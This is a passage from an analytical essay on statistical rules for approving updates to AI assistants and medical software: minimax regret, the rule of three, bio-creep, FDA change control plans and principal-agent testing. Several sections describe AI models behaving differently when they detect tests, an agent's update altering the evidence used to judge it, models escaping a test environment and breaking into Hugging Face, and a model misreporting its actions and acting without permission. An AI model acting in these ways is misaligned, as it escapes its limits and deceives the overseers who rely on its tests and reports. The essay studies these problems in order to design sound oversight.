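An approver can also calculate how large *k* could be before full release stops being the best choice. In the 600-request test, if the measured gain is one point, full release is the best choice as long as *k* is no more than about 2.6 points. The limit rises to about 2.9 points for a gain of two points and 4.2 for a gain of four. People who disagree about the value of *k* may still agree that it is below the limit.

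Without a criterion such as minimax regret, the approver would have little basis for ruling out any approval rule. When a test is accurate, a theorem by Karlin and Rubin lets the approver dismiss any rule that does not use a threshold. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this no longer works when the test cannot settle whether the update is better. The approver then cannot dismiss even a rule that approves only the updates with the worst test results. Making a rule approve more often helps if the update is good and hurts if it is bad, and the same data fit both possibilities.

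These exact results assume normally distributed estimates with known standard errors. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) studies decisions that approximately minimize maximum regret in large samples. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) offers a numerical method for an approver with a list of candidate rules. The method starts by giving every rule the same weight. In each round it finds the state in which the current mixture does worst and reduces the weight of the rules that do badly there. With 100 rules and regret of at most 1, about 92,000 rounds are enough to find a mixture whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of the lowest that any mixture of those rules can achieve.

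### Combining evidence from other groups of users

An approver may have no test results for the people who will get the update but several from other groups. Ishihara and Kitagawa (2021), in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, consider a planner in this position. The planner takes a weighted average of the estimated effects and adopts the policy if it is above zero. Let *s* be the standard error of the average, and *b* the most by which differences between the groups could distort it. The maximum regret is then the largest value, over all possible gains *t*, of

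*t* × Φ((*b* − *t*)/*s*).

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release an update to Portuguese-speaking users. A Spanish test has a standard error of two points, and the update's true effect in Spanish could differ from its effect in Portuguese by up to one point. A much larger English test has a standard error of half a point, but the true effect in English could differ from the Portuguese one by up to three points.

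| Weight on the Spanish test | Weight on the English test | Largest regret in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.62 |
| 76% | 24% | 0.75 |
| 0% | 100% | 2.12 |

The developer should ignore the English test, although it is four times as precise. The middle row uses the weights that minimize the worst-case mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy. Ishihara and Kitagawa, like Yata, found that minimax regret puts more emphasis on avoiding bias than this measure does. If the possible difference between two groups is proportional to how dissimilar they are, the most similar group gets all the weight as the samples grow.

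The choice of weights can reverse a decision. Ishihara and Kitagawa used 14 estimates from job-training experiments in eight countries to judge whether Japan should offer such a program to women aged 25 and over. With their minimax-regret weights, which favored the studies from Nicaragua and the United States, the predicted rise in employment was 5.9 percentage points. With weights that minimize mean squared error, it was 4.6. If employment must rise by five points to justify the program's cost, Japan should adopt the program under the first estimate but reject it under the second.

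They also combined six estimates from four trials of remdesivir for COVID-19. The rule recommended the drug for patients over 50 but not for some younger groups.

Yata applies the theory to a program in Burkina Faso that built schools in 132 of 293 villages, which the government had ranked by a score. He asks whether the program should have expanded to the top 20% of the villages that missed the cut-off. Nobody had seen how those villages would do with new schools, so Yata assumed that average school enrollment, with or without a new school, changes only gradually with the score. For a plausible range of limits on how fast it changes, the minimax-regret rule was not to expand the program. A developer who has tried an update on its heaviest users faces a similar question about whether to release it to everyone else.

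These methods need a limit on how much groups can differ, because without one every rule has unlimited maximum regret. Choosing that limit is their weak point. In the job-training example, Ishihara and Kitagawa set it by checking how well each study's result could guide decisions for the others, and they acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for this choice. Their method also ignores researchers' tendency to publish favorable results, and it can give credible studies more weight only through their standard errors.

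A developer who has not yet run a pilot can choose where to run it with these differences in mind. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues studied where to run an experiment so that its results apply to other places. Giving every site an equal chance of selection was usually not the best plan. When one site was the closest match to every place of interest, their method selected it almost every time.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

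The results above concern average effects. When a rare failure never occurs in a test, the approver still needs to know how high its rate could be. Under the statistical "rule of three", if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

1. If the failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*nq*) when *q* is small.
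2. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, at least one failure would appear in more than 95% of tests.
3. Setting exp(−*nq*) equal to 0.05 gives *q* = ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

The last column of the table applies the limit to a service that handles 500 million requests a week, one for each of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a week still possible |
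|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 2.5 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 500 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the approver needs about 4.7 million trials for the same assurance.

Developers can run fewer trials if they know which kinds of requests could cause failures. Suppose an update can cause a disaster only when someone asks about drug doses, and one request in 1,000 is about doses. If 3,000 dose questions produce no failures, the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 among dose questions, and below about one in a million among all requests. If the update can also fail on other topics, this calculation doesn't account for those failures.

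The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. If failures could be ten times as common in practice as in the test, the limit is 30/*n*, and the approver needs 30 million clean trials. Three million variations on 1,000 prompts are not independent, so they give much less assurance than three million independent trials would. Testers who look for failures usually find them faster, but if they find none, the rule does not apply because they did not choose their prompts at random.

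A trial also counts as free of failures only if someone would have noticed a failure. In OpenAI's user tests, a flattering answer that earned a thumbs-up counted in the update's favor instead of as a failure.

### Models that behave differently under test

Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that leading language models can often tell a test from real use. Some models broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. An approver therefore has reason to assume a larger *k*.

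Unrealistic test conditions matter when they distort the comparison between the old version and the update. If they raise both versions' scores by five points, the measured gain is still accurate. But if the update is better than the old version at recognizing tests, its measured gain may be too high.

In that case the possible error is mostly in one direction. Suppose the test might overstate the update's gain by up to four points but would not understate it. The true effect then lies between τ − 4 and τ, with a midpoint of τ − 2. The approver can subtract two points from the measured gain and treat the remaining doubt as an error of up to two points either way. In the 600-request test, that error is below the threshold of 2.5, so the minimax-regret rule is to release the update to everyone if its measured gain is more than two points, and to nobody otherwise.

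This adjustment does not work for rare, severe harms. If a model misbehaves only when its inputs show no signs of a test, it could pass three million trials and still fail often in real use. The approver would then need evidence from real use, or limits on what the model can do.

A developer can estimate *k* by comparing past updates' gains in tests with their gains in real use. If the two figures never differed by more than two points across 50 updates, two points is a reasonable starting value. However, past differences may understate *k*, because newer models may be better at recognizing tests and an update may fail in a way the developer has never measured, as happened with GPT-4o.

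Beyond a certain point, it is better to make tests more realistic than to make them larger. Developers can use recent requests from real users, remove clues that reveal a test, and check a sample of conversations from a limited release for problems that ratings would miss. If these steps reduce *k* from two points to one, a test of 2,400 requests can keep the largest expected regret to about 0.5 points instead of 1.0, which adding requests to the original test could never achieve.

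## Approving a long series of updates from an interested proposer

Even if a test matches real use perfectly, an approval rule that works well for one update can work badly over a hundred. Suppose an approver releases any update to the assistant that passes a non-inferiority test against the previous version with a margin of two percentage points, and each update lowers the success rate by one point. If the tests are large enough, nearly all the updates pass because each loss is within the margin. After ten approvals, the success rate has fallen from 60% to 50% even though every decision followed the rule, a gradual decline called bio-creep.

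Rules without a margin can also lose a lot over a series of updates. With a 600-request test, the empirical success rule's largest expected loss is 0.34 points per decision. If a proposer submitted 100 updates of the most damaging size, the total expected loss would be about 34 points. A 5% test would keep that total under two points, whichever harmful updates the proposer chose. But if the proposer submitted ten updates that each raised the success rate by 2.9 points, the 5% test would miss about 17 of the 29 points available. The best rule for a series therefore depends on what the proposer is likely to submit.

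### Six policies for medical software

The biostatisticians Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon compared ways of approving a long series of updates in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The software they consider decides whether a patient has a condition. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. They count an update as acceptable if it lowers neither measure by more than 0.05 and raises at least one.

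Manufacturers may want to change a product for reasons that have nothing to do with patients. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that companies have used unnecessary changes to make comparison harder for competitors, to extend patents, and to sell a supposedly improved version. They therefore assume that a manufacturer can submit any update, including a harmful one, and tested six policies:

- Never update.
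- Approve everything.
- Test each update against the original version at the 5% level.
- Test each update against the latest approved version at the 5% level.
- Test each update against every earlier approved version, with a fixed allowance for errors.
- Do the same with an allowance that grows when updates prove to be real improvements.

The fixed allowance works as follows.

1. An approval counts as an error if the update is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. An update that is close to the latest version but well below the original is therefore an error.
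2. The approver compares the update with the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the same significance level, because a bad update gets through only if it passes a comparison that it should fail.
3. Each new update uses up part of the allowance, which limits the expected number of errors in any 15 periods to 0.2. The approver can spend that part again once the test is old enough.

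Under the last policy, the approver earns extra allowance only when an update is demonstrably better than the previous benchmark. If every approval earned extra allowance, a manufacturer could build it up by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated four kinds of manufacturer. The first submits updates that alternately lower sensitivity and specificity by 0.025 while raising the other by 0.0125, so every two updates lower both by 0.0125. The second improves its software for 15 periods and then alternates between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. The third retrains one model on a growing set of data. The fourth submits updates that raise both measures by 0.04 over the version in use. The table gives the average sensitivity over each simulation. The policies rank in nearly the same order by specificity.

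| Policy | Steady decline | Alternating | More training data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | ends up no better than guessing | 0.762 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the original | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Compare with the latest | 0.761 | 0.791 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Compare with all, fixed allowance | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
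| Compare with all, growing allowance | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

When updates got steadily worse, comparing each one only with the latest version led to about nine approvals, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. The policies that compared each update with all earlier versions approved about one, and sensitivity ended near 0.78.

Yet comparing updates with the latest version gave the highest performance when updates alternately improved and worsened. Once the software had improved, the latest version was a demanding standard, and a 5% test let good updates through more easily than the error allowances did. Comparing with the original did much worse because the original's sensitivity was only 0.697, so updates could pass while being far worse than the version in use. This policy approved about 42 updates and ended at 0.749, compared with about 0.80 for the three stricter policies.

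Never updating is the benchmark for excessive caution. It was the best policy only under steady decline, where its average sensitivity was 0.004 higher than that of the policies with error allowances. In the other three simulations, it was 0.07 to 0.25 lower than theirs. The largest gap exaggerates the harm of never updating, because the first model in that simulation had learned from only 20 patients. But never updating also lowered sensitivity by 0.09 when a third or more of the updates were getting worse.

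Across the four simulations, the largest shortfall from the best policy is 0.35 for never updating, about 0.10 for the policies with error allowances, and 0.08 for comparing with only the latest or only the original version. By this measure, the error allowances are slightly too cautious. However, a longer steady decline would increase the shortfall from comparing only with the latest version, because that policy does nothing to stop it.

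Feng, Emerson and Simon found that no automatic policy could control errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updates. An approver that can never reuse its error allowance eventually has too little left to approve anything. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

### When conditions change

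These policies assume that an update's performance relative to older versions stays roughly the same over time. Feng, Emerson and Simon also simulated updates that were worse on average but better in some periods, because patients and conditions kept changing. In that simulation, the policy with a fixed allowance approved updates at the wrong times. Its sensitivity averaged 0.687 and ended at 0.633, while never updating averaged 0.712 and ended at 0.773.

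But leaving software unchanged is also risky when conditions change, because the old version may get worse. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a method that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs many approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to very optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have done well. In the standard version of this technique,

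weight of a strategy ∝ exp(−*r* × its total past loss),

where *r* controls how fast the weights adjust. If *r* is 1 and two strategies have past losses of 10 and 12, the first gets 88% of the weight.

The software can also decline to make a prediction, for example by leaving the case to a doctor. The method counts each refusal as a fixed loss and uses only versions whose likely loss is not much higher than that. Feng proves that the average loss is then at most the loss from a refusal plus a chosen margin. If a refusal counts as a loss of 0.20 and the margin is 0.05, the average loss is at most 0.25, even if the manufacturer submits only bad updates. In simulations and tests on real data, the method refused more often when performance frequently dropped and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

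The guarantee requires a limit on how fast conditions can change, a correct answer for every case in the monitoring data, and an acceptable alternative to the software. A hospital may have a doctor who can read a scan instead, but a user whose request an AI assistant refuses may have no alternative.

### A limit on the total loss

Lonkar's rule for agents that modify themselves deals with bio-creep by comparing the agent's protected abilities with a fixed reference version. If the developer wants to adopt a newer version as the reference, that version must first pass a "bridge test" against the old one. Let *t* be the largest loss that the rule tolerates in an update, and *r*₁ to *r*ₖ the largest losses that *k* bridge tests tolerate. Lonkar proves that

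current performance ≥ original performance − (*t* + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ).

The proof adds up the possible losses. The current version is at most *t* below the latest reference, and each reference is at most *r* below the one it replaced. With a margin of two points for updates and one for each bridge test, an agent that has changed its reference five times can have lost at most seven points, however many updates it has adopted. If the developer had instead compared each update with the previous version, each of 100 updates could have lost two points.

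The bound holds with 95% confidence across all tests in the series. The developer divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the tests, giving test number *j* a share proportional to 1/*j*². Because these shares have a finite sum, testing can continue indefinitely within the 5% limit, but later tests have to be larger. With two measures, the hundredth test needs about 2.9 times as many tasks as the first for the same precision, and the thousandth about 3.8 times. Rejected updates count as tests too, because otherwise a proposer could keep submitting harmful updates until one passed by luck. If 20 such updates each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

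Lonkar's bound applies only to the abilities the developer chose to protect, and only while the measures and the kinds of task stay the same. It also lets an ability improve and then fall back almost to the reference level, as happened when Feng, Emerson and Simon compared updates only with the original. The developer can prevent this by making the improved version the new reference.

### The FDA's change control plans

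Since December 2022, US law has allowed a medical device manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. The device must be safe and effective without any of those changes, so a manufacturer cannot win approval for a poor device by promising to improve it later.

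The law also contains a safeguard against bio-creep. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. If the older device was changed under a plan, the U.S. Code requires manufacturers to use the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. A series of small losses under one plan therefore can't lower the standard for the next device. But quality could still decline over several devices if the FDA cleared each one by comparing it with the last.

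The law says the FDA may set performance requirements, but it doesn't specify how a manufacturer should compare an update with earlier versions while a plan is in force. The FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

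Other rules are unfinished. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on such devices in the coming year and to finish its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use.

Under a plan, the manufacturer tests its own updates and profits from releasing them. The approver therefore has to consider how the approval rule affects which updates the manufacturer submits.

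### Approval as a game

Tetenov treats approval as a game between an approver and a proposer who already knows whether the proposal is good. He offers this as an explanation for strict tests, which would otherwise imply that the approver counts a harm 102 times as much as a missed benefit. The approver first announces a test. The proposer then decides whether to run a trial, which costs *c* whatever the outcome, and gains *b* if the approver accepts the result.

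1. If the proposal has a chance *A* of passing, the proposer's expected profit is *b* × *A* − *c*. A trial is worth paying for only if *A* is greater than *c*/*b*.
2. In a one-sided test, a proposal with no effect passes with a probability equal to the significance level. A harmful one is less likely to pass and a beneficial one more likely.
3. If the approver sets the level at *c*/*b*, every harmful proposal has less than the required chance of passing, so its proposer loses money on average and doesn't run the trial. Every beneficial proposal has more than the required chance.
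4. If the level is higher, some slightly harmful proposals become profitable.
5. If the level is lower, it deters no additional harmful proposals, because nobody was submitting them. It only makes beneficial ones less likely to pass, and some of them no longer repay the cost of a trial.

Suppose a trial costs $10,000 and approval is worth $100,000, so *c*/*b* is 10%. The table compares a 10% test with a 5% test. Effects are in standard errors, and profits are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

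| True effect | Chance of passing at 10% | Expected profit | Chance of passing at 5% | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1% | −$9,000 | 0.4% | −$10,000 |
| 0 | 10% | $0 | 5% | −$5,000 |
| +0.2 | 14% | $4,000 | 7.4% | −$3,000 |
| +1 | 39% | $29,000 | 26% | $16,000 |
| +2 | 76% | $66,000 | 64% | $54,000 |

Both tests keep out every harmful proposal. The 5% test also keeps out the smallest improvement and rejects the larger ones more often. With a 20% test, a proposal with an effect of −0.2 would have a 15% chance of passing, and its proposer would make about $5,000 on average.

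Worst-case caution also allows some approvals in this game. When an approver has no influence over which proposals arrive, maximin usually means never approving anything. Here the approver can guarantee that submitting a harmful proposal is never worthwhile for the proposer, so the worst expected result is zero, the same as never approving. A maximin approver can therefore use the test and benefit from the good proposals that pass.

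Proposers are rarely certain about their own proposals. Tetenov shows that the same level still works if proposers' beliefs are uncertain but sensible and the test results follow a normal distribution. The result also requires a condition on how a proposer's gain from approval depends on the proposal's quality.

### What the level would be for drugs

*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) estimates the deterrent level for final-stage drug trials, on which firms spent an average of $119.2 million. Tetenov had no direct figure for the profits from approval, so he used the $802 million that firms spent on research and development per approved drug, which another study had found was about equal to average profits. The deterrent level for an average drug is then 119.2/802, or 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times the average, which lowers their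 level to 2.7%.

A conventional 5% test is therefore stricter than necessary for the average drug and too lenient for a top seller. If a firm's drug doesn't work but its approval would be worth the average $802 million, the firm would expect 5% of that, about $40 million, from a trial that costs $119 million. With a potential top seller, it would expect about $221 million, so the trial would be worth running. A 1% test would reduce that to $44 million and deter the firm.

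These figures are rough because they use averages for costs and profits that vary greatly from drug to drug. The formula also requires the profit from approving a drug with no effect, which may be lower than the average because doctors could stop prescribing it. Tetenov adds that the comparison with conventional levels assumes approval depends on a single test.

An approver who has to use a fixed significance level can change *c* or *b* instead. A 5% test might discourage a firm from testing a good drug for a rare disease, because the drug would have few buyers. Tetenov gives the example of the US Orphan Drug Act, which tried to lower the cost of trials for such drugs and increase the reward for approval.

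### Why a Bayesian approver would be more lenient

A Bayesian approver always sets its threshold below the level that deters every harmful proposal. Suppose the approver starts at that level and lowers the threshold by a small amount *s*.

1. Every beneficial proposal becomes more likely to pass. The total gain is roughly proportional to *s*.
2. A few harmful proposals become profitable, but only those with effects just below zero. Both their number and the harm each one does are roughly proportional to *s*, so the total loss is proportional to *s*².
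3. When *s* is small, *s*² is much smaller still, so the gain exceeds the loss.

How far the Bayesian lowers the threshold depends on what share of potential proposals are harmful. Tetenov proves that as this share approaches 100%, the Bayesian's threshold approaches the fully deterrent one. He thinks such pessimism can be reasonable, since anyone could invent thousands of useless education reforms, whereas good ideas are scarce. The approver can't easily measure the share, because existing tests already discourage people from submitting bad proposals. An approver who relaxed the rule after seeing mostly good updates might therefore start receiving more bad ones.

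### Cheap tests need strict levels

Software updates are often much cheaper to test than drugs. If the test is automatic and approval is worth a lot, a developer can afford to submit many bad updates in the hope that one passes by chance, so the level has to be very low. The next table assumes that approval is worth $1 million, and its last column gives the number of requests needed for an 80% chance of approving an update that raises the assistant's success rate from 60% to 62%.

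| Cost of a test | Deterrent level | Required estimate | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5% | 1.645σ | 3,700 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 2.33σ | 6,000 |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 3.09σ | 9,300 |
| $100 | 0.01% | 3.72σ | 12,500 |

The last level is 500 times as strict as the first, but the test needs only about 3.4 times as many requests. A strict level is therefore practical where testing takes few resources, unless the improvement is very small or experts have to grade the answers by hand.

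The approver could also charge a fee for each submission. A fee of $49,900 would raise the cost of the $100 test to $50,000 and allow a 5% level. But it would also discourage developers from submitting good updates that were not very profitable, and it would do little to deter a developer that paid the fee to itself.

The rule still works against repeated attempts as long as each one costs *c*, because an attempt that loses money on average does so no matter how many came before it. But the approver must set *c* to the cost of one attempt, not the developer's whole testing budget. If a developer can privately run a $100 test many times and submit only the best result, *c* is $100.

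### Later models of the game

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates et al., 2022) also studies approval as a game, and it prompted several further papers. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) considers how a proposer's attitude to risk affects the decision to submit. A proposer who dislikes risk needs a chance of approval above *c*/*b* before paying for a trial, so a somewhat more lenient test would still deter them. A startup that would otherwise go bankrupt has less to lose, and may submit an update that an established company would not.

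*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) deals with proposers who differ from one another. The drug figures show that these differences matter, because a single level of 14.9% would make useless drugs with very large potential sales worth testing, while a single level of 2.7% would make some good drugs with average sales not worth testing.

Proposers may also be able to change or stop an experiment as results arrive, a case studied in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026). The option to stop early can make a bad update worth testing. In the $10,000 trial, suppose the proposer pays $2,000 for the first fifth of the data and continues only if the estimate so far is above zero. With a useless update, this happens half the time, so the trial costs $6,000 on average. The update still has about an 8% chance of passing the 10% test,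 which is worth $8,000 on average, so the proposer can expect a profit. The approver should therefore calculate the test's level from what the proposer expects to spend, not from the price of a full trial.

The same paper mentions a later Bayesian version of the game by Bates and co-authors. One possible connection is that the approver can learn something about the update from the proposer's willingness to pay.

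1. A proposer with accurate but uncertain beliefs pays for a trial only if the overall chance of passing is at least *c*/*b*.
2. The chance that the update is useless or harmful and also passes is no higher than the significance level.
3. The probability that an approved update is useless or harmful is therefore at most the significance level divided by *c*/*b*.

If *c*/*b* is 10% and the approver uses a 1% test, at most one approved update in ten is bad. When proposers are uncertain, a test level below *c*/*b* can be useful because it makes approved updates more trustworthy, but the approver also misses more good updates.

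### When an AI system proposes its own updates

Some assumptions behind the deterrent level fail when an AI agent proposes changes to itself. The company that runs the agent pays for the test, and the agent may gain nothing from approval. Without a cost that influences what the agent proposes, the ratio *c*/*b* has no clear meaning. If the company has trained the agent to get its updates approved, the agent behaves as if *b* were large and *c* were close to zero. The deterrent level is then also close to zero, and almost no update could pass.

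The agent may not know whether its update is good, and its beliefs may be badly wrong. Tetenov's extension to uncertain proposers assumes that the proposer holds beliefs the approver would accept if it knew them. An agent that is overconfident about every idea would keep submitting bad updates even if it did respond to costs.

Tetenov also assumes that the trial produces honest data. Lonkar warns that an agent's update can change how the evidence against it is produced, for example by altering the agent's prompt, its choice of tools or the format an AI evaluator sees.

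An approver can rely on limits that work whatever the proposer's motives. Lonkar's cap on errors covers updates that an agent has designed in response to earlier results, provided that the developer freezes each update before drawing fresh test data and keeps the agent from seeing or influencing those data. Limiting the agent to, say, ten tests a month would partly replace the cost that Tetenov's game relies on, since a test used on a bad update would be unavailable for a better one. The limit would improve the agent's choices only if the agent could tell good updates from bad ones and had been trained to prefer the good ones.

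The company that owns the agent is still an interested proposer. It pays for tests and profits from releases, so a deterrent level can affect how many of the agent's proposals it passes on to an outside approver. If the company is also the approver, it can relax the rule whenever a profitable update fails.

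## Whether approvers err towards caution or haste in practice

A government regulator has reasons to be strict, unlike a company that approves its own updates, which has reasons to be lenient. If an approved drug injures patients, newspapers report the injuries and legislators ask who approved it, but patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never hear of it. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could not find a single congressional investigation of the agency's failure to approve a new drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count.

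Suppose blame makes a regulator feel 10% of the harm from a bad approval but only 1% of the loss from a wrongful rejection. The regulator then acts as if Tetenov's weight on harm, *K*, were 10. It tests at the 20% significance level instead of the 50% level of the empirical success rule, even if it considers the two losses equally bad.

A developer in a race tends to err towards haste, because a delay loses it sales and its lead over rivals, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad release. If the developer receives 15% of an update's benefits and bears 5% of its harm, its *K* is one third. In the 600-request test, it would release an update that did up to 0.8 points worse than the old version. The bias is weaker when a bad update hurts the developer's own customers, who can leave, as OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update suggests. It is stronger when the victims are strangers,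 such as the targets of a cyberattack.

Other pressures can offset these biases. In 1988, AIDS activists made the victims of delay visible by protesting outside the FDA's headquarters for faster access to experimental drugs. Lawsuits and bad publicity give developers some reason to be careful.

### New drugs after 1962

The best evidence on excessive caution comes from drug regulation. US law had required proof of safety since 1938. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked, and ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

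The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how the law affected the number of new drugs. He fitted a model of drug introductions to data from before the law, using the size of the drug market as one predictor, and projected that firms would have gone on introducing about 40 drugs with new active ingredients each year. They introduced about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

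The loss would have been small if the missing drugs were mostly useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors gradually stop prescribing drugs that don't work, so if the law had kept out many such drugs, demand for new drugs should have held up better after 1962 than before. He found little sign of this. He then used demand for new drugs to estimate how much patients would have been willing to pay for the missing ones above their price. After subtracting the money saved on ineffective drugs, he estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

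Critics questioned whether the law caused the whole decline, since firms may have been running out of easy discoveries and thalidomide would have made them more careful under any law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same requirements. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the US rules roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, a large effect but well short of the whole decline.

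FDA officials argued that the missing drugs were mostly of little medical importance. Peltzman's measure of value also depends on what doctors and patients believed about drugs, and some drugs they believed in may not have worked. His calculation is least informative about rare disasters, because a few years of sales data may not include one.

### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) compared the benefits of the resulting faster approvals with the possible harm.

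1. They estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the law.
2. They used sales data to value the earlier access, at $7 billion to $20 billion for consumers and $7 billion to $11 billion for producers.
3. They converted the combined gain of $14 billion to $31 billion into health at $100,000 for each year of life, which gives 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.
4. For the harm, they took drugs that firms submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Assuming that slower review would have prevented all the harm from these drugs, they arrived at an upper bound of about 56,000 life-years lost.

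The gain is between 2.5 and 5.5 times the upper bound on the loss, so faster review was worthwhile for anyone whose *K* was below 2.5. However, the losses are years of life, while the gains are amounts of money converted into years of life, and part of that money was profit. If only consumers' gains are counted, the low estimate falls to 70,000 life-years, not much above the upper bound on the loss. If insurance or advertising led patients to take drugs of little use to them, sales would overstate the health benefit.

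The upper bound also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data.

Philipson and colleagues studied how fast the FDA worked, not how much proof it required. A regulator with more staff can approve the same drugs sooner without accepting weaker evidence, so their result does not show that the FDA's significance levels were too strict. The analysis of test levels by disease, however, suggests that many were. Together, the studies make a reasonable case that the FDA was too slow with ordinary drugs in the periods studied. They offer little guidance on products that can badly hurt people who never used them.

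### Models that OpenAI held back

When a developer rejects a change to a product, users keep a version they know. They lose at most the difference between the two versions, which the developer can often measure. A model with new abilities may have no existing version that does the same work, so the developer knows less about its benefits and dangers. Training or testing such a model can also cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it.

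OpenAI faced this second problem in the summer of 2026. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that in July two of the company's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in a different model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model has such abilities if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

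OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown that followed. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. For the most serious alerts from its monitoring system, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

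This is close to worst-case caution, since the company acted on a danger it had not confirmed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, describes the same practice: if tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, OpenAI treats it as having crossed it. But OpenAI uses the worst case only to decide which safeguards to require, and it resumes work once they are in place. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, within five weeks of the announcement. A maximin approver would have held the model back even with the safeguards in place.

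The company estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. It said that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure for the delays or for what users lost because of them.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was closer to an ordinary update, because GPT-6 Astra was already in use. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the new version was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it had got worse in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the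 model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The decision resembles Lonkar's rule for agents that modify themselves, in which a large gain on the main task cannot make up for a loss in a protected ability. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company said it had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorized behavior, which sounds more like expected value. OpenAI published no estimate of the improvements' value or the harm the model might have done. The delay was probably short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). If GPT-6.2 did correct the problem, a month's wait for a somewhat better assistant is a minor drawback compared with releasing an agent that misreports its own actions.

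OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out requirements for each stage of a model's life cycle. Researchers first keep the model in an isolated environment. Staff then use it inside the company under close monitoring, before OpenAI releases it to the public with protections against misuse. This is staged approval, although the first stages widen the model's access to real systems more than its group of users. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but this again doesn't show whether the delay is justified.

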